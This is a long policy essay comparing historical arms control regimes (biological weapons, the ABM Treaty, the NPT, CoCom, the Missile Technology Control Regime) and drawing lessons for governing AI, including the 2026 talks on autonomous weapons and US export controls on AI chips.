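Limits on bombing cities collapsed partly by accident. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Outright bans have held up better in war than rules that permit some uses. The United States and the Soviet Union did keep to complicated treaties, but only two parties had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built in peacetime.

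Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept to some informal understandings. Fear of retaliation matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

These conditions are easier to apply to past cases than to new ones. Analysts often judge a weapon's value after seeing whether states kept it, so an abandoned weapon can look less useful than it may have been. Scharre and Lamberth also derived their conditions from the same history they try to explain. They build on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts adds that powerful states often try to restrain weapons that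 could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed. Disruptive capabilities are therefore the hardest to control, even though the strongest states have reason to limit them.

### Limits set before a weapon was in use

An early ban takes away nothing that armed forces already depend on, but governments may refuse to give up a weapon whose value they cannot yet judge. Drafters may also misjudge how a weapon will develop, as they did with poison gas. In 1907 states also failed to foresee how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers, so they banned air attacks on "undefended" cities.

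The cases in Scharre and Lamberth's table can be roughly sorted by timing, though the table does not do this. Seven entries match the successful early limits that Lamberth and Scharre list, which cover blinding lasers, biological weapons, environmental warfare, and weapons on the seabed, in space, on the moon and in Antarctica. Six more concern technologies that were new around 1900, namely expanding bullets, gas projectiles, bombs dropped from balloons, air attacks on undefended cities, and two sets of proposals on submarines. Of these, only the ban on expanding bullets lasted.

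On this count, early limits succeeded in 8 of 13 cases (62 per cent) and other limits in 16 of 28 (57 per cent). That difference is too small to mean anything with so few cases, and it depends on which limits are classed as early. The ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and the tacit restraint on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons could also count as early, which would change the figures to 11 of 16 and 13 of 25.

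One of the six limits from around 1900 succeeded, compared with all seven of the later ones. The failed limits mostly restricted weapons that proved very useful in war, while four of the later limits kept weapons out of places where states had little reason to put them. Of the seven later limits, only the ban on biological weapons covered development. The others restricted deployment or use and left states free to do research. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about control at the research stage.

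### The no-substitute claim

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from much of the same history. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when no other weapon could readily do roughly the same military job. Small states have given up powerful weapons, but they could rely on a great power for protection, while a great power has no comparable protector.

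Emery-Xu and colleagues test the claim on three treaties that may look like counterexamples. The ban on blinding lasers provides a fourth test.

| Agreement | State of the technology | What it limited | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | States had rockets and satellites but no nuclear weapons in orbit | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | Nuclear missiles on land and at sea |
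| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Several states had developed weapons | Development, production and stockpiling | Nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Both superpowers were building their first defences | Deployment, and the development of some types | None for protecting a city, though threats of retaliation could deter an attack |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Armies were close to being able to field them | Use of lasers designed to blind permanently, and their transfer | Lasers that dazzle temporarily |

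### Biological weapons and the Soviet violation

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. British analysts thought that such weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". They could also harm the side that used them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a ban suited the great powers because biological weapons were a cheap alternative for poorer states. The convention has no inspection system because the parties did not think inspection was possible. On this account, they signed anyway because cheating by others would not have threatened their security.

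The Soviet Union was a leading sponsor of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme soon after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's full size only after a senior Soviet scientist who had worked on it defected in 1989, well over a decade after the expansion began. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

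The Soviet violation supports the no-substitute claim but weakens the explanation for it. If nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant, the Soviet Union had little reason to spend so much on them. Either Soviet leaders misjudged the value of biological weapons, or these weapons could do things that nuclear weapons could not. In the second case, the United States gave up a useful weapon that the Soviet Union kept. Either way, this is not an example of both superpowers restraining the development of a powerful weapon.

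### Nuclear weapons in orbit

No state is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and Scharre and Lamberth count the Outer Space Treaty as a success. The superpowers gave up little by signing it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, both had largely given up on putting weapons in space by then, and both could monitor compliance from the ground. A warhead in orbit would also have added little to the missiles they already had.

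The Outer Space Treaty did not stop the superpowers from developing related weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union fielded a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The United States did not treat this as a violation. The treaty therefore shows that rivals can agree to keep weapons out of a place, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stop work on a weapon they wanted.

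### Missile defences

The ABM Treaty is the hardest of the four to explain with the no-substitute claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned developing and testing missile defences that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. A working defence would have been highly disruptive because it would have let one superpower attack without fearing retaliation.

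The claim still holds because the missile defences of 1972 did not work well enough to count as powerful. Either side could have overwhelmed the other's with more missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the historian Lawrence Freedman's view that building them would have wasted money without changing the strategic balance. The United States completed the one site it chose to build and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, but it broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one.

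The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to improving technology, while Scharre and Lamberth emphasise American fears of missiles from North Korea and Iran. The two explanations are compatible, because an imperfect defence is more useful against a few missiles than against thousands. Both suggest that a limit agreed while a technology is weak may not last once the technology improves or new rivals appear.

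### Blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers is the best example of a ban that came before use. Many armed forces could build such a weapon, but none has fielded one. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind permanently, whatever their power, so its drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. It does not ban research or production.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success of the protocol on blinding lasers partly to how little military capability it removes. Soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which has much the same effect in battle. They are also still allowed to kill enemy soldiers, and it is not obvious why blinding them should be worse. The protocol shows that states can ban a new weapon before anyone uses it, but it also fits the no-substitute claim, because a close substitute was available.

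### How much the claim proves

All four agreements are consistent with the claim, partly because it has so many conditions. A counterexample would have to involve major powers, cover development, and concern a powerful weapon with no substitute. The requirement that there be no substitute is particularly flexible. If nuclear weapons count as a substitute for biological weapons, an analyst can probably find a substitute for almost any weapon that a nuclear power has given up.

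Emery-Xu and colleagues also make the broader claim that no arms control treaty since the mid-nineteenth century provides a precedent for verifiable limits that constrain the major powers. This is harder to defend, because they list the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as a precedent for international verification. The convention bans development and provides for inspections, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. It is compatible with the narrower claim, since these states had other powerful weapons, but it shows that major powers will accept inspection in some circumstances.

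### Why early successes are hard to see

The no-substitute claim relies on comparing how states treated powerful and weak weapons, but analysts usually learn which weapons are powerful by seeing them built and used. If states restrain a technology early, analysts may never learn how powerful it would have been. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* makes the related point that governments may not know a new weapon's value when they decide whether to limit it.

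Suppose scientists foresee ten weapons, five of which would be powerful. States abandon four at the research stage, including two of the powerful ones, and build the other six. A historian later sees three powerful weapons that states did not restrain, and four abandoned ideas that nobody thinks of as powerful. The historian may conclude that states never restrain powerful weapons, when in fact they restrained two of the five.

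The ban on environmental warfare could be a hidden success of this kind. A convention of the late 1970s prohibited altering the environment for hostile purposes in ways that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Scharre and Lamberth believe that some of these weapons would have had military value, but no state has developed them far enough to show it.

One way to avoid this problem is to examine what officials expected at the time. A weapon that both rivals expected to be decisive but still left undeveloped would be a clear counterexample to the no-substitute claim. The British assessment of biological weapons instead supports the claim, because it shows that officials expected little from them before the ban. Secret violations also make the record look better than it is, as the Soviet programme did for years. The objection therefore makes the no-substitute claim less certain,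 but it is not evidence that states have restrained powerful technologies early.

### Asilomar and control by scientists

The usual example of scientists controlling their own research is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists replaced their moratorium on recombinant DNA work with safety rules. Their consensus shaped later standards in the field. From 1976, American researchers with federal health funding had to follow official guidelines.

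Emery-Xu and colleagues emphasise how limited the aim was. The moratorium was always temporary, and scientists were the most determined to end it. Many would have rejected stricter rules, and some resented the rules they got. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, for example, complained that most participants had no experience with dangerous microbes. The organisers also tried to keep the discussion technical and avoid legal enforcement where they could, which left the public with little say.

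The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA worked because safety rules were a much lighter burden on the participants than a continued ban, and because they depended on one another for their reputations. These conditions don't hold for a secret weapons programme. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union was starting to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. An agreement among scientists who published their work could not bind secret Soviet laboratories.

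Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the birth of gene-edited babies as a failure of the Asilomar approach. This is a harsh test, because the births came more than 40 years after the conference, which was mainly about laboratory accidents. But they do show that professional disapproval will not stop every researcher.

At their own Asilomar conference in 2017, AI researchers agreed on a set of principles but, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, adopted no concrete measures to contain risk. Protest by Google employees had a more definite result. After thousands of them objected to a Pentagon project that could have improved the targeting of drone strikes, the company let its involvement lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

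### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main current attempt to limit a military use of AI before it becomes widespread concerns lethal autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) defines these as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon but may not know what it will strike, when or where. Not all such weapons use AI, and many military drones do not qualify because a person still chooses the target.

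States have discussed autonomous weapons for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement that also produced the protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report set out elements for a future agreement but did not decide whether that agreement would be legally binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news article.

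Campaigners wanted the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They also warned that states were reportedly already testing and deploying such weapons. If so, states have little time left to agree on a ban before the weapons are widely used.

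The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

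The positions of the main parties were as follows:

- **United States.** It opposed legally binding rules. It has long argued that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons, and in earlier talks it proposed a non-binding code of conduct.
- **Russia.** It also opposed binding rules. Diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, said that its procedural objections had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.
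- **China.** In 2018 it told the talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them so narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that few if any real systems would qualify.
- **States seeking a treaty.** About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are central, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

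Scharre and Lamberth's two conditions help explain why the talks have been so slow. Autonomous weapons may be very useful, so several major arms producers want to keep them. A remotely piloted drone is a substitute only while its radio link works, and an enemy can jam it. A limit would also be hard to verify, because an autonomous weapon can look the same as one that a person controls, and its owner could change the software after an inspection.

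Past cases suggest different prospects for the two parts of the campaigners' proposal. A ban on weapons that target people would resemble the successful ban on blinding lasers, though states would give up far more military value. Rules for the remaining weapons would resemble the convention's old rules on land mines and incendiary weapons, and states often broke those rules.

States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where opponents have no veto. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in October 2026. The campaign against land mines is a precedent. When the convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and 122 signed it the next year. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2016, 158 states had no stockpiled anti-personnel mines left.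 The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has used such mines extensively in Ukraine.

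## Studies of the nuclear and missile nonproliferation regimes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the land-mine ban, imposes different obligations on different member states. It has nevertheless been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

### The exchange, and Kennedy's warning

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear sites. In return, other members help it with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (2020) notes that these five have made relatively little progress on disarmament. Four other states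 have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15, 20 or 25 by the 1970s, which is 6 to 16 more than there are today. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the nonproliferation regime with the low total.

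Ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Six had done so before the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect. India, South Africa and Pakistan then built theirs while outside the treaty, and North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, after leaving it. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a good record, but a state that wanted a bomb could stay out of the treaty.

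### What joining changes

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join the treaty. The other 20 are interested, and ten of them join. The treaty has no effect, so half of the interested states pursue a bomb whether or not they have joined. Then 5 of the 90 members pursue one (about 6 per cent), compared with 5 of the 10 outsiders (50 per cent). Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the treaty cuts pursuit by a factor of nine.

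CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the real data have the same problem. Some governments never wanted a bomb and joined the treaty gladly. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. Still others inherited membership from a previous government and couldn't leave without revealing their plans. Nobody can reliably tell these groups apart, because a government that wants a bomb will pretend it doesn't. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, 6 found less proliferation among members, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

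Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, based on its circumstances. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that looked alike except that one country was a member and the other was not. In the invented example, they would compare interested members only with interested outsiders, and the false effect would disappear.

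An effect remained in the real data. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for states outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. These figures are much higher than for an average country because they describe states that face a threat and have the industry to build a bomb. If the probabilities stayed constant for ten years, about 50 per cent of such states outside the treaty would start a programme, compared with about 11 per cent of those inside it.

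CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but not proof of causation. Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, which excludes secret ambition. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Cases of proliferation are also few, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began, so recoding a handful of events can change a finding.

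The estimate also doesn't measure the treaty's total effect, because it only compares members with non-members in a world where the treaty exists. It leaves out the benefit when a country forgoes nuclear weapons because its neighbour has joined the treaty, or because suppliers have become stricter with everyone. The total effect could therefore be larger than the figures suggest, or smaller if some states stayed out because they secretly wanted nuclear weapons. The evidence supports some effect, but it can't show how much of the gap of 6 to 16 states between Kennedy's warning and the actual number is due to the treaty.

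The effect may also vary from decade to decade. Kaplow argues, in work that includes *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), that the drivers of proliferation have changed over time.

### Superpower collusion and security guarantees

The two superpowers did much of that "everything else." Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) for the view that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to uphold the treaty. To see why they might, suppose each superpower gains 1 if an ally of its own gets a bomb and loses 3 if an ally of its rival does. Each ends up with −2 if both let their allies arm, and with 0 if both hold them back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the superpowers played it for decades, so each could respond to the other's cheating by letting its own allies arm.

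There is some direct evidence of such cooperation. The two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure stopped it. (This seems to contradict the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that the South African programme was entirely undetected, although outsiders did not detect the bombs it later built.) But collusion had limits. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

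Great powers' security guarantees, rather than the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, may explain why some states did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, for example, had the industry to build a bomb but relied on the United States for protection. If protected states were also the most willing to join the treaty, some of the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu found may be due to the protection. Their matching would correct for this only if it accounted for how much each state trusted its protector, which is harder to code than whether an alliance exists.

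Security guarantees did not always work either, since Britain and France built bombs as American allies. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that alliances do less to prevent proliferation than people usually assume, and that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop a programme that has already started. If he is right about the second point, a guarantee matters most at the research stage.

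The two explanations overlap, because security guarantees were also one way the superpowers controlled their allies. On the collusion account, the regime weakens when the great powers stop cooperating, even if every alliance holds, whereas on the security-guarantee account it weakens when allies lose confidence in their protector, regardless of what Washington and Moscow have agreed.

### Help with civilian and military programmes

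The treaty's exchange is awkward because suppliers offer nuclear technology in return for restraint. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

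Self-selection is a problem here as well, because a country already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. By contrast, Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that nuclear energy increases a country's technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to notice and gives suppliers something to cut off. The two findings are partly about different things, since an agreement to train scientists differs from a working power programme. Training scientists could aid proliferation even if supplying a power programme gave the supplier leverage over the recipient.

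Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower kind of help that he calls sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He combined case studies with a statistical analysis of all countries from 1945 to 2000, controlling for other reasons to want a bomb and other means of building one. States that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states above a certain level of industrial development.

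Israel is his clearest case. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of a commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help, got none, and still has only a rudimentary civilian programme.

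But only three of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in Kroenig's period (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance, so refusing it would not have stopped the other six. Assistance was also not always enough to produce a weapon. Iran received enrichment technology from Pakistan, and American intelligence estimated in 2007 that it might be able to produce weapons as early as 2009, but it still has none. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and plutonium plants from 1958 and withdrew its help in 1960, but China still tested a bomb four years later.

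### Why designs are not enough

France's help to Israel included practice, which builds tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. A centrifuge for enriching uranium, for instance, spins a large metal cylinder at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep it from crashing. Kroenig reports that Iraq tried several enrichment methods without success between 1981 and 1991, in a programme that cost many billions of dollars overall. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

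Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue more broadly in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years because shipyards and arms factories already had most of the skills required. Modern weapons have far more parts, which interact in ways that designers discover only by testing, and the knowledge of how to make them work is spread across whole organisations. Their main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter with its J-20. Chinese hackers stole a great deal of American aircraft data, but the J-20 flew with Russian engines for years because Chinese firms couldn't make good enough ones.

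China has since fitted its own engines, so even in this case the barrier only delayed it. The argument applies less to technologies where more of the skill ends up in the product. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn to make the blades, but someone who steals an AI model may lack only the skill to train the next one.

AI could also lower this barrier for older weapons. Allison and Herzog worry that language models trained on open science may guide less experienced people through steps that once required a specialist. They model a contest between proliferators' ability to hide and inspectors' ability to detect, starting with 20 points for hiding and 50 for detection. Hiding improves quickly and then levels off, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis, as when inspectors gained broader powers after missing Iraq's secret programme. They chose the numbers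 themselves and do not offer them as a forecast. The asymmetry they describe is plausible, but a bomb still requires fissile material, and the plants that make it are much easier to spot than a laboratory where someone assembles a weapon.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls restrict access to equipment, and so indirectly limit the practical experience people gain by using it. From 1950 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members kept lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Exceptions required unanimous consent, so any member could block another's sale.

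Computers were among the dual-use goods under embargo. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. The embargo was only one cause of that lag. Soviet industry was bad at mass-producing reliable components, and the planners' decision to copy guaranteed that their machines would be behind. Still, the embargo did lead the Soviet Union to build its own, inferior computers.

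Companies also evaded CoCom's controls in the early 1980s, when the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Nobody can say with confidence how many years CoCom delayed the Soviet armed forces overall, because there is no way to observe how they would have developed without it.

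CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is weaker. Its members, now 42, exchange information about arms transfers every six months and agree on lists of goods to control, but each government decides for itself what to license. The members added some surveillance and hacking software to the lists in 2013. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the change from CoCom to Wassenaar as an example of how controls erode. Excluded buyers complain, firms at home want the sales, and once the threat recedes, few people see a reason to resist this pressure. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that observers generally regard Wassenaar as very successful, but it's hard to know what would count as failure when each member makes its own licensing decisions.

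Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires consensus among its members, which include Russia, so any one government can block a new control. CoCom had instead given each member a veto over exports. In 2022 and 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to proposed controls on quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Several members then adopted matching national rules, and by 2024 much of the coordination was taking place outside the arrangement.

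### Missiles

In 1987, seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement. Its strictest rule covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to refuse nearly all sales of such systems and never to sell factories for making them.

The case most often cited as a success for the Missile Technology Control Regime is the Condor II, a missile Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The project depended on European firms, and Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s after members of the regime cut off supplies. Argentina's government by then also wanted good relations with Washington, which contributed to the outcome.

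Controls worked less well against India. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy rocket engines fuelled by liquid hydrogen from the Soviet Union, together with the technology to build them. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to sell the engines without the technology. India first flew its own version successfully in 2014, about two decades later. This long delay affected India's space programme rather than its missile programme. Such engines suit satellite launches better than missiles, because the fuel boils off and crews can't keep a rocket ready to launch. India's missiles used solid fuel, and in 2012 it tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

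The United States refused to sell large armed drones to most countries, which mostly helped other sellers. China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold them to several American partners in the Middle East. Turkey, which had also failed to buy armed American drones, developed the Bayraktar TB2. The TB2 is too small to fall under the regime's strictest rule and has since been sold to more than 30 countries. In 2020 the United States began interpreting that rule less strictly for slower drones.

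The missile cases differ mainly in what alternatives the buyer had. Argentina had no second supplier and little reason left to continue. India had a large space programme and a steady purpose, and Turkey could make an adequate drone from parts that were mostly available on the civilian market. A laggard like Argentina may give up, while one like India or Turkey will probably become a producer, and sometimes a rival exporter.

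### NPT+ for artificial intelligence

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a similar regime for AI, which they call NPT+. It would limit the most powerful systems to a small club of states, set norms for how those states use them, and compensate everyone else. Compensation could mean letting outsiders use an AI system over the internet without possessing it, much as the nuclear treaty offers access to nuclear power but not to nuclear weapons.

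They favour this partly because, like other nonproliferation measures, it preserves the leading powers' advantage and doesn't require the consent of the states it excludes. Inspectors can monitor goods crossing borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring what a state does within its borders. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

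This last advantage disappears at the research stage. When nobody has the capability yet, no group of existing holders wants to keep others out, and a successful cheater would be the first to have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, so its record is mostly about how to stop more countries from acquiring a weapon that others already have.

Three obstacles face any such regime, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Commercial pressure erodes it, as happened to CoCom. Great powers neglect it or excuse their friends. And monitoring may be too hard, which they think more likely for AI than for nuclear technology, except perhaps for the chips. They then name conditions under which NPT+ would fail or fall short:

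- **The benefits require the dangerous inputs.** If ordinary economic life depends on the same chips as advanced AI, excluded countries won't tolerate the restrictions. Access over the internet is an answer only if they trust the club not to cut it off.
- **The restriction is partial.** A state with some computing power, but less than its rivals, may skip safety measures to keep up.
- **The reward for taking risks never falls.** Once the superpowers could each survive an attack and strike back, one more warhead was worth little, and they could agree to cap their numbers. If each more powerful AI system keeps offering a large advantage, the club's own members will go on taking risks, and keeping others out will not make the technology safe.

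The last condition is the most serious problem for the proposal, because NPT+ leaves the United States and China free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this and say it is too early to tell whether AI will level off as nuclear arsenals did. If developers learn to build systems that reliably do what their makers intend, states might have little reason to use riskier ones, and a club might then be enough.

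### The nuclear regime in 2026

The treaty's members review it about every five years. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The last agreed document dates from 2010. The Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, president of the 2026 conference, produced four drafts, and Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

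Jiji Press blames the conference's failure on disagreement over disarmament, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the conflict over Iran as the main reason. States could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's failure to meet its obligations that also declared that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States had insisted on references to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Viet then asked states to agree at least on a procedural text about improving the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. Chatham House suspects that the conference might have failed for another reason even without the dispute over Iran.

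A failed conference does not change any state's legal duties, and states kept the treaty through the failures of 2015 and 2022. The behaviour of the great powers is more worrying. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union warned the United States about a third country's nuclear test site, but in 2026 Russia sided with Iran over a procedural text. If the regime depended on collusion between the superpowers, the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu measured may not last without it.

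The nuclear powers' side of the exchange has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, and said he wanted a wider arrangement that included China, which is expanding its arsenal. He has also threatened to resume nuclear testing. The levelling-off that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe is therefore less settled than it looked when they wrote.

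Iran had pursued what Allison and Herzog, following the political scientist Vipin Narang, call hedging, which means developing the ability to make a bomb under cover of a civilian programme while delaying the decision on whether to make one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, although Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no bomb. Neither country has bombed North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

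## Export controls on AI chips: the record so far

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to do with AI chips roughly what NPT+ would do with AI, but it has no treaty and offers little in return to China, the main country it excludes. The researcher Haydn Belfield called the early rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

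### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Developers train large AI models on processors that do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American firm Nvidia and manufactured by other companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the best ones using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies from South Korea and the United States dominate its production.

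Almost every step of chipmaking uses American tools and software, and the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips on that basis. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to make a chip for a Chinese customer.

A chip control limits how many good processors a country has, and therefore how large a model its developers can train and how many people can use it. It doesn't restrict ideas, which travel in papers and with people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

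Even where they apply, the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and keep a barred company from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these conditions are not met. Since 2022, much of the US government's work on the controls has been an attempt to close these gaps one at a time.

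### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) summarizes the rule's aim as limiting the development and production in China of certain chips and chipmaking equipment. The rule restricted a processor only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted models but exchanged data more slowly.

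A year later the Bureau closed that gap by tightening the limit on processing speed. On the same day it published *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a separate rule on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower processor with unusually fast memory.

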